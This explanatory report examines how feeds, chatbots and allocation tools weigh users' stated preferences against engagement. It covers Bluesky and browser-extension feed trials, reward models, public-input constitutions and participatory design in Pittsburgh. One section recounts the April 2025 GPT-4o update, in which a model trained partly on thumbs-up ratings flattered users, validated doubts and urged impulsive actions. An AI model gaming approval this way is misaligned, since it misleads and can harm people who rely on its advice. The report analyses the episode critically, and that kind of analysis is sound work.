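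The interviewees then built a news feed for a fictional person, choosing from 15 posts. Their feeds put trustworthy sources first and contained about as much political variety as a feed ordered by engagement, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit. This may be because the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the interviewees decided, as designers, what somebody else ought to see, from posts the researchers had balanced in advance. It's much easier to choose a varied feed for another person. A platform that wants to avoid one-sided feeds might get further by asking users what a good feed should contain than by asking which posts they want, although users may find the resulting feed dull and read something else.

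### Trials on working feeds

William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues compared three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in *Nature*. They randomly assigned each of 2,000 users one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms, one was reverse-chronological, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific posters. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

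Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts alone at 57.3%. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share any differently from the others. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

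The university's two descriptions of how the diversified feed worked conflict. According to the press release, the feed showed less from the loudest accounts and also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, it only showed less from the loudest accounts, regardless of content. The fall in toxic content is a finding about who writes toxic posts if Kellogg Insight is right, but partly a direct result of the algorithm's design if the press release is. The enjoyment result is interesting either way because it came from users' own reports.

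Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed as an imitation of a commercial one, without the many corrections that a large company adds to its formula. Brady says users did not leave the new feed out of boredom, but two months is a short time, and study participants may put up with a feed they would otherwise abandon.

A much larger trial covered platforms whose own algorithms the researchers could not replace. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for up to six months around the same election. Participants had either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

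- posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning moved up;
- the same, but with insults and outrage also moved down;
- political posts gave way to ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties;
- political posts gave way to ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to find valuable;
- news from 95 credible sources of varied politics appeared among the other posts.

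On average, the five new feeds reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and lowered the combined index of polarisation by 0.027 SD. The effect is very small, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the feeds had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about 40% of the time. However, all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction, and a similar experiment on X found a slightly larger change. In that experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down people's feeds for a week in the summer of 2024.

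Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Since an outsider's reordering increased time on X, the site's own ranking was not maximizing time spent. Either X was aiming at something else or its formula was not very good at achieving that goal. The figures cover only desktop use, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

The new feeds also made users' reported experiences slightly worse. An index of four questions about the previous two weeks fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the news feed and the one that challenged stereotypes. A platform that chose its algorithm by users' reports or by time spent on Facebook would have rejected the news feed, even though it was one of only two that clearly reduced polarisation on its own. Less hostility between parties benefits people who may never open the app, and a survey of users' own experiences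 doesn't measure that benefit.

Feeds can also change users' political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run in collaboration with their owner, Meta, had found no such effects on political attitudes.

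None of these trials ranked posts by what each user said they wanted. The designers decided what a better feed would contain, then surveyed users about it. In the terms of the knee studies, users' reports were the endpoint, not the label. The trials therefore show that platforms can rank by something other than engagement without driving people away, but they don't show that stated preferences are the right thing to rank by.

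### What platforms disclose about surveys

Platforms have trained on survey answers for years. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already did this. A 2019 paper describes how YouTube predicts users' survey responses and uses the predictions in ranking. Facebook wrote in 2021 that it predicted whether people would find a post inspirational or worth their time, and Instagram wrote that it asked whether short videos were entertaining or funny. Most of these public statements date from 2019 to 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues' summary of them doesn't include how much weight any company gives to surveys. In 2025, Milli and colleagues thought engagement still dominated.

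Leaked documents have revealed some results. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it tried a model trained on signs of dislike, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. This raised people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time by 3.3% and cut the spread of inflammatory viral content by 8–10%.

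The companies most want to know whether surveys keep users coming back, which they call retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although others did not. Cunningham and colleagues say in their summary that item surveys can increase retention, but acknowledge elsewhere that they know of no clear public evidence. Several of them worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest and had good reason to know, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust. Even if a model's predictions correlate with retention, using the model would not necessarily raise it.

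Surveys may also serve the company's preferences rather than its users'. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but answers to a question chosen this way support a decision the company has already made.

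### The case for clicks

Platforms have reasonable arguments for relying on engagement. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds, and over the next three months the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Survey answers are also much scarcer than clicks, and the models trained on them are weak. Direct controls don't solve the shortage, because on most platforms only a few percent of people ever use them.

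People may also give answers that sound good. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers below 4 on five-point scales, which is why a YouTube survey offered several grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". They also got quite different answers when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make people angry. An economist would add that a user who clicks gives up some time, whereas a user who answers a survey gives up nothing and commits to nothing.

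The drop in use under chronological feeds is a poor argument against surveys, because hardly anyone proposes to discard engagement data. Milli and colleagues want platforms to give stated preferences more weight alongside clicks. The worry that people give answers that make them look good is more serious, but it doesn't fit the Twitter audit very well. People trying to look good would presumably have asked for balanced politics, but users in the audit openly said they preferred their own side.

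Time spent is also ambiguous, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model of the impulsive and reflective selves, and short experiments make the ambiguity worse. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing some of its quality terms for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Those terms measured the quality of posts rather than users' wishes, but a survey term could easily behave the same way. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, so they see the lost clicks but not whether people come back.

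## User ratings and public input in the training of chatbots

Most chatbots have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A rating is a stated preference, like a response to a survey on a social media feed, but users give it within seconds of reading. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings more influence over training and had to withdraw the updated model within days. OpenAI and others have also asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave.

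### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually show people two or more answers to the same question and ask which is best. They then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict people's choices. Often they use the logit model, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney patients, with the reward model's score as the value of each answer. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that the people comparing answers are usually a small group of paid contractors, who take instructions from an even smaller group of company employees.

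If 60% of people choose a flattering answer over a candid one, the flattering answer's score will be about 0.4 higher. A chatbot trained hard enough to maximise the score will flatter people every time, rather than 60% of the time, and the 40% who preferred candour will have no effect on the result.

Approval is also a proxy. Someone who asks whether to resign after a quarrel with her manager may like an answer that praises her courage, but she won't know for months whether it was good advice. The resulting fault is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's pursuit of approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it instead of improving its answers.

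### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weights on these signals shape the finished chatbot, so the objective resembles the clinic's sum.

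The April update to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, combined changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It hasn't published the weights of the reward signals, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen.

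| Answer | Primary signal | Ratings signal | Total, ratings weight 0.5 | Total, ratings weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 |

The primary signal favours the candid answer by the same margin in both cases, but at the higher weight the ratings outvote it.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the launch. Results from its standard tests of ability and behaviour were generally good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

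The trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval, much as the hospital software did well when its makers checked it against cost. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it.

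The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let worries about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users look good.

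### What OpenAI says it optimises for now

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said the company tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

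Return visits are a doubtful measure of a chatbot's usefulness, since people also return to chatbots that flatter them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, describes daily and weekly return rates as OpenAI's decisive measures of success when GPT‑4o became so agreeable.

Long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT‑4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. Other users or their families have sued OpenAI over suicides and mental breakdowns, and doctors have linked the model to psychotic delusions, although such a link doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. The users who protested had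 known it for months, so it might well have scored highly in a survey of long-term satisfaction.

A later survey would do better to ask whether the advice worked. A month after a conversation, a developer could ask a random sample of users what they had done and whether they regretted it, then compare their answers with the thumbs ratings they had given at the time. OpenAI did not report such a comparison in either of its accounts of the April update. If the ratings and later answers often disagreed, the developer could train a model to predict the later answers and use its predictions as a reward signal, as platforms do with surveys about posts. However, the people whom the advice had harmed most might be the least likely to reply.

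OpenAI has instead turned to experts. More than 90 physicians helped it write scoring guides for long conversations. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company also worked with 170 mental health professionals, and more recently consulted over 80 licensed experts for a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions and recognises an emergency. This is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that AI systems follow the standards of their role, but it lacks the negotiation with stakeholders that they called for.

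### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence on some points. The company had little reason to falsely admit to overriding its own testers, and millions of users could see when the model changed.

The accounts are much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It did not report training the same model with and without the ratings signal, which it would have to do to find out how much that signal contributed. The Decoder reported that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update and that managers overrode the warning because engagement came first, but OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the warning came from a team outside that testing, but confirming that would require internal documents.

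Outside researchers can test the released models directly. OpenAI says that GPT‑5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends mentions two outside studies that also found improvements in newer models. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT‑5.2 much safer than GPT‑4o, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT‑5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional. These studies make it more believable that the newer models are better, but they don't confirm the two-thirds figure or show which change in training was responsible.

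### Principles from a thousand Americans

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI also mentioned plans for "broader, democratic feedback". Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, had already tried something similar with the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic uses a training method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements replace many of the human comparisons, so the public can influence training by changing the principles.

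Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race, because the survey company did not track it, and they left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a new constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

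They then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, and a statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement that 98% of a large group and 60% of a small one agreed with would score 0.59. If the large group contained four-fifths of the participants, about 90% of all participants would agree with the statement, but it would still have missed the final list, where the lowest score was about 0.72.

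This protects minorities, but it also favours statements that nobody could object to. Klingefjord and colleagues single out a principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Huang and colleagues take the low disagreement as a sign of common ground, but accept that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of these ideas also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

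They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, which chess players also use, turn wins in head-to-head comparisons into a rating. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this only just statistically significant. (Their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text treats a high score as good.)

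The clearest difference was in a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, race and disability. The training was otherwise the same, so the constitution is the most likely reason. Few studies of stated preferences have such a well-controlled comparison.

Another test measured how closely each model's opinions matched those of Americans with different politics. The public model matched every group less closely, from very liberal to very conservative, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably because of the principles about impartiality. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so similarity to the public is a poor test of whether a model does what the public asked for.

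No test measured that directly, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the models were asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public model answered with evidence, and the other model declined to answer. But two of the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences, so the examples can't show how common such differences are. The raters who compared the models were hired workers from another company. It would have been more informative to show the original participants unlabeled pairs of answers and ask which model behaved as they had wanted.

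### Rankings from nineteen countries

OpenAI instead started with judgements about particular answers and worked towards general principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each saw five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings.

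A language model, GPT‑5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by how well they fitted the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

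OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model suggested new wording and tested whether the new wording would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether the explanations supported them. The researcher could infer that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent. The first method missed this, but it doesn't depend on a researcher reading every explanation, which would be impossible with a million participants.

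OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The study led directly to changes in a document, but OpenAI trained no new model for it, so there is no measurement of whether ChatGPT's behaviour moved closer to what the participants wanted.

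### Ranking values by wisdom

Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that votes on statements reveal values. They want to collect values, which they define as criteria that people use when choosing and care about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but she values a place where they can talk intimately. Keeney draws a very similar distinction between means and ends.

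One study recruited 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a chatbot might be asked: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, or one asking for a description of the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The language model GPT‑4 then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If somebody began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT‑4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. For 97% of participants, the result was a card listing those things, such as ways to help the girl find people in her life with more experience.

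To rank the cards, the researchers had GPT‑4 write stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. They then ranked the cards in the finished "moral graph", which had 85 cards and 100 arrows, using PageRank, an algorithm best known from web search that gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked cards. The card most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anybody choosing the experts. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 13 of the 60 people with this experience had produced the card.

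Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own card's place in the graph was fair, and the method scored better on questions about trust and representation than two Polis exercises that the researchers ran for comparison. But participants gave these ratings right after a chatbot had helped them put their values into words, so the ratings also reflect approval in the moment and might have been different a month later.

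The stories are a bigger problem, because the researchers prompted GPT‑4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One test would be to have GPT‑4 write the opposite story for a second group and see whether that group also agrees.

Participants were about as likely to approve a card from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost anything, which is their criticism of Polis statements.

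To use the graph as an objective, a developer would identify the kind of situation at each point in a conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for it, and reward answers that follow the card. The researchers did not train a model this way in the study. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a later grant of $5,550 towards fine-tuning an open-source model with synthetic data.

### Small, optional and run by the company

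A truly random sample of 1,002 people measures the share who agree with a statement to within about three percentage points, so the objection critics often raise first, that such exercises are too small, is fairly weak for a national sample. It is a stronger objection to OpenAI's study, because about a third of the participants lived in the United States. That leaves around 37 for each of the other 18 countries, too few to reveal much about any of them.

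Who takes part in public input matters more than how many people do. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that it's unclear how this affects who signs up. She also notes that "the public" could mean a chatbot's users, people who answer surveys, or anybody with a problem to report, and that the choice affects which concerns researchers hear about. For example, a representative sample of a few hundred people might not include anyone whom GPT‑4o had seriously harmed.

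The hardest objection to answer is that the companies controlled these exercises. Anthropic and its partners wrote the first 21 statements, decided which submissions to remove and chose the cutoff. OpenAI picked the prompts and decided which proposals to accept. Neither company had to run its exercise or act on the results. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who used to work on governance at Meta, recalls that companies and governments saw many of the early exercises as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from their main decisions.

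Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work is highly imperfect and say it could do harm by distracting from the need for public influence over how AI companies are run. In its defence, they say they gave every participant the same chance to propose and vote, and tried to keep their own judgement to a minimum. They and OpenAI published their data, so other researchers can test whether a different cutoff or ranking model would have changed the results.

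OpenAI has a more substantial argument for keeping the final decision. Its participants judged each prompt in isolation, and a persuasive political message that looks harmless in one conversation could manipulate voters if a chatbot sent it to millions. The organ studies had the same problem, since judging between two patients is different from judging a whole system. This is a reason for staff to overrule participants, but it is also a reason to ask the public about the system, as Zilberstein and colleagues did with hearts. A company could also commit itself in advance, for example by promising to adopt any change with a stated level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing.

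Some newer exercises depend less on a single developer. Rose reports that public forums that Meta began with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have grown into a project shared by several companies. He also reports that Utah and Snohomish now have citizens' panels on AI, though these advise more on policy than on how to train a particular model. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from giving input to exercising oversight. Such a council would need access to more than a constitution or a Model Spec, because the fault in April 2025 lay in the weights on the reward signals, which OpenAI has not published.

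## Case studies of participatory design

OpenAI and Anthropic collected the public's views on chatbots, then decided on their own how to use those views. In participatory design, designers share that decision with the people a system affects. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way for workers to help plan their own jobs and workplaces. Most of the evidence on it comes from case studies, in which researchers work with a small group, sometimes for months, and record the process and the issues people raised. Case studies can bring out objections that nobody would have thought to put in a survey. They seldom show whether participation left anybody better off, because researchers usually can't compare the organisation with a similar one that built the same system without participants.

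### From being asked to having a veto

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation and places the power they give people on a four-step scale. For example, if a clinic consults its patients about a scheduling system, the patients rank three schedules that the designers wrote. If it includes them, they debate the three schedules. If it collaborates with them, they help write a fourth. If the patients own the process, they decide how to run it and what it produces, so they can conclude that the clinic needs another nurse instead of software.

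Delgado and colleagues suggest asking why a project involves participants, what is open to change, who takes part, and how, without claiming that every project should hand over ownership. A project can be open on one of these points and restrictive on another, as a well-documented case in Pittsburgh shows.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Volunteers drive the food to recipient organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff called dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations, and they often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so a fifth of the recipients received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm that would save time and spread the food more fairly, but its staff didn't know how to weigh distance against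 need. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips favour recipients there, and trips to poorer areas mean more driving for volunteers.

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes how the researchers spent a year building the algorithm with 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree.

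The clients who eat the food did not take part. The researchers thought they generally knew too little about how it reached them, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Leaving clients out is a serious gap in a project about how much need should count, although the researchers planned to include them later.

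The researchers chose the eight factors the algorithm could consider, taking those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the recipient's size, the time since its last donation, the number of recent donations, and the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food of the neighbourhood it served.

Each participant could then build a model of their own priorities in two ways. In the first, they answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. One might be a pantry ten minutes away that got food last week, and the other a shelter 35 minutes away, in a much poorer area, that has had nothing for two months. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the factors to each person's choices using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is like the logit model except that the random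 part of each judgement follows a bell curve.

In the second, participants wrote their own scoring rule, for instance giving up to 30 points for a short drive. They tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparison questions to retrain their first model.

To help each person choose between a model fitted to their choices and one made of their own rules, the researchers tested both on 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted model predicted 83% of answers on average and the rules predicted 78%. The comparison slightly favours the fitted models, because many people had built them last. Participants also saw both models as unlabelled graphs, and every pair on which the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their rules. One man preferred his rules, even though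 they predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles and he distrusted his own case-by-case choices.

People's priorities changed as they worked. One volunteer had favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others, then decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. A staff member wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but when she chose between pairs of options, she favoured short trips and recipients that had waited longest, because the pairs made her think about daily operations. She kept the model based on her choices rather than the one based on her rules. A designer using only one of the two methods would have recorded quite different priorities for her depending on which one it was.

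### How the models voted

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks every available recipient, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The researchers asked whether all the groups should have equal influence, and all but one participant said no. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or tied them for smallest, because donors' part ends when the food leaves the building.

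Each group's votes are divided equally among its members. With all 23 models voting, each staff member has about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient organisation and volunteer about three, and each donor fewer than two. The participants chose this arrangement, but it leaves nearly half the votes with the three staff members, who already ran the service.

Lee and colleagues argue that manipulation is unlikely, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and nobody can foresee what a false answer will achieve. That is convincing for travel time, which changes with every donor, but less so for an organisation's size, which stays the same. An after-school programme with 20 clients could gain a little from every vote by pretending to favour small organisations.

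The software shows the dispatcher the top 12 recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher decides. Almost all participants liked this, since a dispatcher may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as who makes peach pies.

The staff learned from the models that some of them favoured mid-sized recipients and others large ones, although they had all been applying the same mission. Some volunteers cared most about short drives, as the staff had assumed, but others gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from volunteers who complained.

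### Distance and need

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median trip | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
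| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of all donations when the dispatchers chose the recipients and about 20% when the algorithm did.

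The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on both distance and need, which the participants had spent a year weighing against each other. It could do so because the dispatchers weren't making the trade-off well. They were busy and tended to remember the organisations they had called recently. Any sensible formula that considered all 380 eligible recipients might have beaten them. The researchers compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice, so the results don't show how much the participants' weights added beyond a simple formula.

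The simulation also assumed that the chosen recipient would accept the donation, though it excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take that kind of food. A dispatcher may have picked a distant pantry because nobody at the nearest one answered the phone. The Gini index counts organisations equally, regardless of how many people they serve. One participant's pantry served 500 people a month and another's after-school programme served 20, so an equal number of donations would give each child at the programme 25 times as much food as each person at the pantry.

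### What stayed in use

In 2019, Lee and colleagues described putting the system into regular use as their next step. A simpler tool followed. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use, now has a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, which gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients for each donation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the 2019 project, for identifying the factors that matter. That account says the tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. The account mentions no individual models or voting, so the algorithm that the participants built probably did not go into regular use.

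The two factors that raise a recipient's rank are the two that staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Recipients, volunteers and donors gave roughly equal weight to every factor, including poverty and income, except size. Food Rescue Hero wanted to add figures on food insecurity but left them out because they don't cover all the areas where its partners work. That doesn't explain why the poverty and income figures that the 2019 algorithm used are missing.

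Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that, within a few months of wide release, more donations were going to organisations that had previously received few. Ridge, one of the organisation's directors, writes in *People Over Algorithms* that recipients in the lowest quarter have doubled their number of deliveries since the launch. But organisations that get very little food in one period will tend to get more in the next regardless of the software, and for some of them doubling may mean going from one delivery to two. A comparison with similar cities that didn't yet have the feature would be much more informative.

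### Writing a definition of fairness

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked people to write the fairness measure itself, whereas participants in Pittsburgh set the weights on factors that others had chosen. Banks and regulators usually check a model for fairness by picking a protected attribute, such as gender, and a standard metric. Demographic parity, one of the most popular metrics, requires the model to approve each group at the same rate. A common rule accepts a gap if the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one, so a bank that approved 60% of men and 50% of women would pass.

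The researchers worked individually with 18 people who had no training in AI, using a model that predicts whether a loan applicant is a good credit risk. The participants said in their own words what fairness meant to them, and the researchers then showed them eight standard fairness metrics as examples. With a prototype tool, the participants could use one of these, combine several, build a new formula, or set rules about which information the model could use. They also chose how much unfairness to tolerate. If they couldn't express an idea with the tool, they explained it or sketched it on paper, and a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

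One participant's metric was the probability that the model would predict good credit for foreign workers who had paid late in the past but were actually good risks. An audit by gender or age alone would not have examined that group. Other criteria concerned how the model reaches its decisions. Participants could require, for example, that gender not contribute, or that foreign-worker status count for less than credit history.

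Luo and colleagues found that people's ideas of fairness took shape as they looked at the model's features. Looking at the features makes abstract ideas usable, but it makes people less likely to raise something the bank doesn't record. The resulting criteria also have technical weaknesses that participants couldn't easily have spotted. Only 200 cases were available for testing, and if 20 of them met all the conditions in a detailed metric, each mistaken prediction would change the result by five percentage points. A rule that gender must not contribute has the same weakness as the hospital software, which disadvantaged Black patients even though it never used race.

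Twelve of the participants had been approved for a loan before, five had never had one, and one didn't say, so they were not the people with the most to complain about. The study shows that people without training can write a measurable definition of fairness with about an hour and a half of help, but because no bank had to use their criteria, it doesn't show that a lender would accept them.

### Turning a wish into a weight

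Most companies don't provide a researcher who writes code on request, even for their own staff. For *Orbit*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) spent five months with a team of 50 responsible for software that ranks products for sale. Less technical colleagues, such as product managers, often had good ideas from watching customers. But they had only a vague notion of the current objectives, so they made requests without knowing what the ranker could achieve while balancing several goals. Engineers then had to work out how to express each request as an objective, which usually took weeks of discussion.

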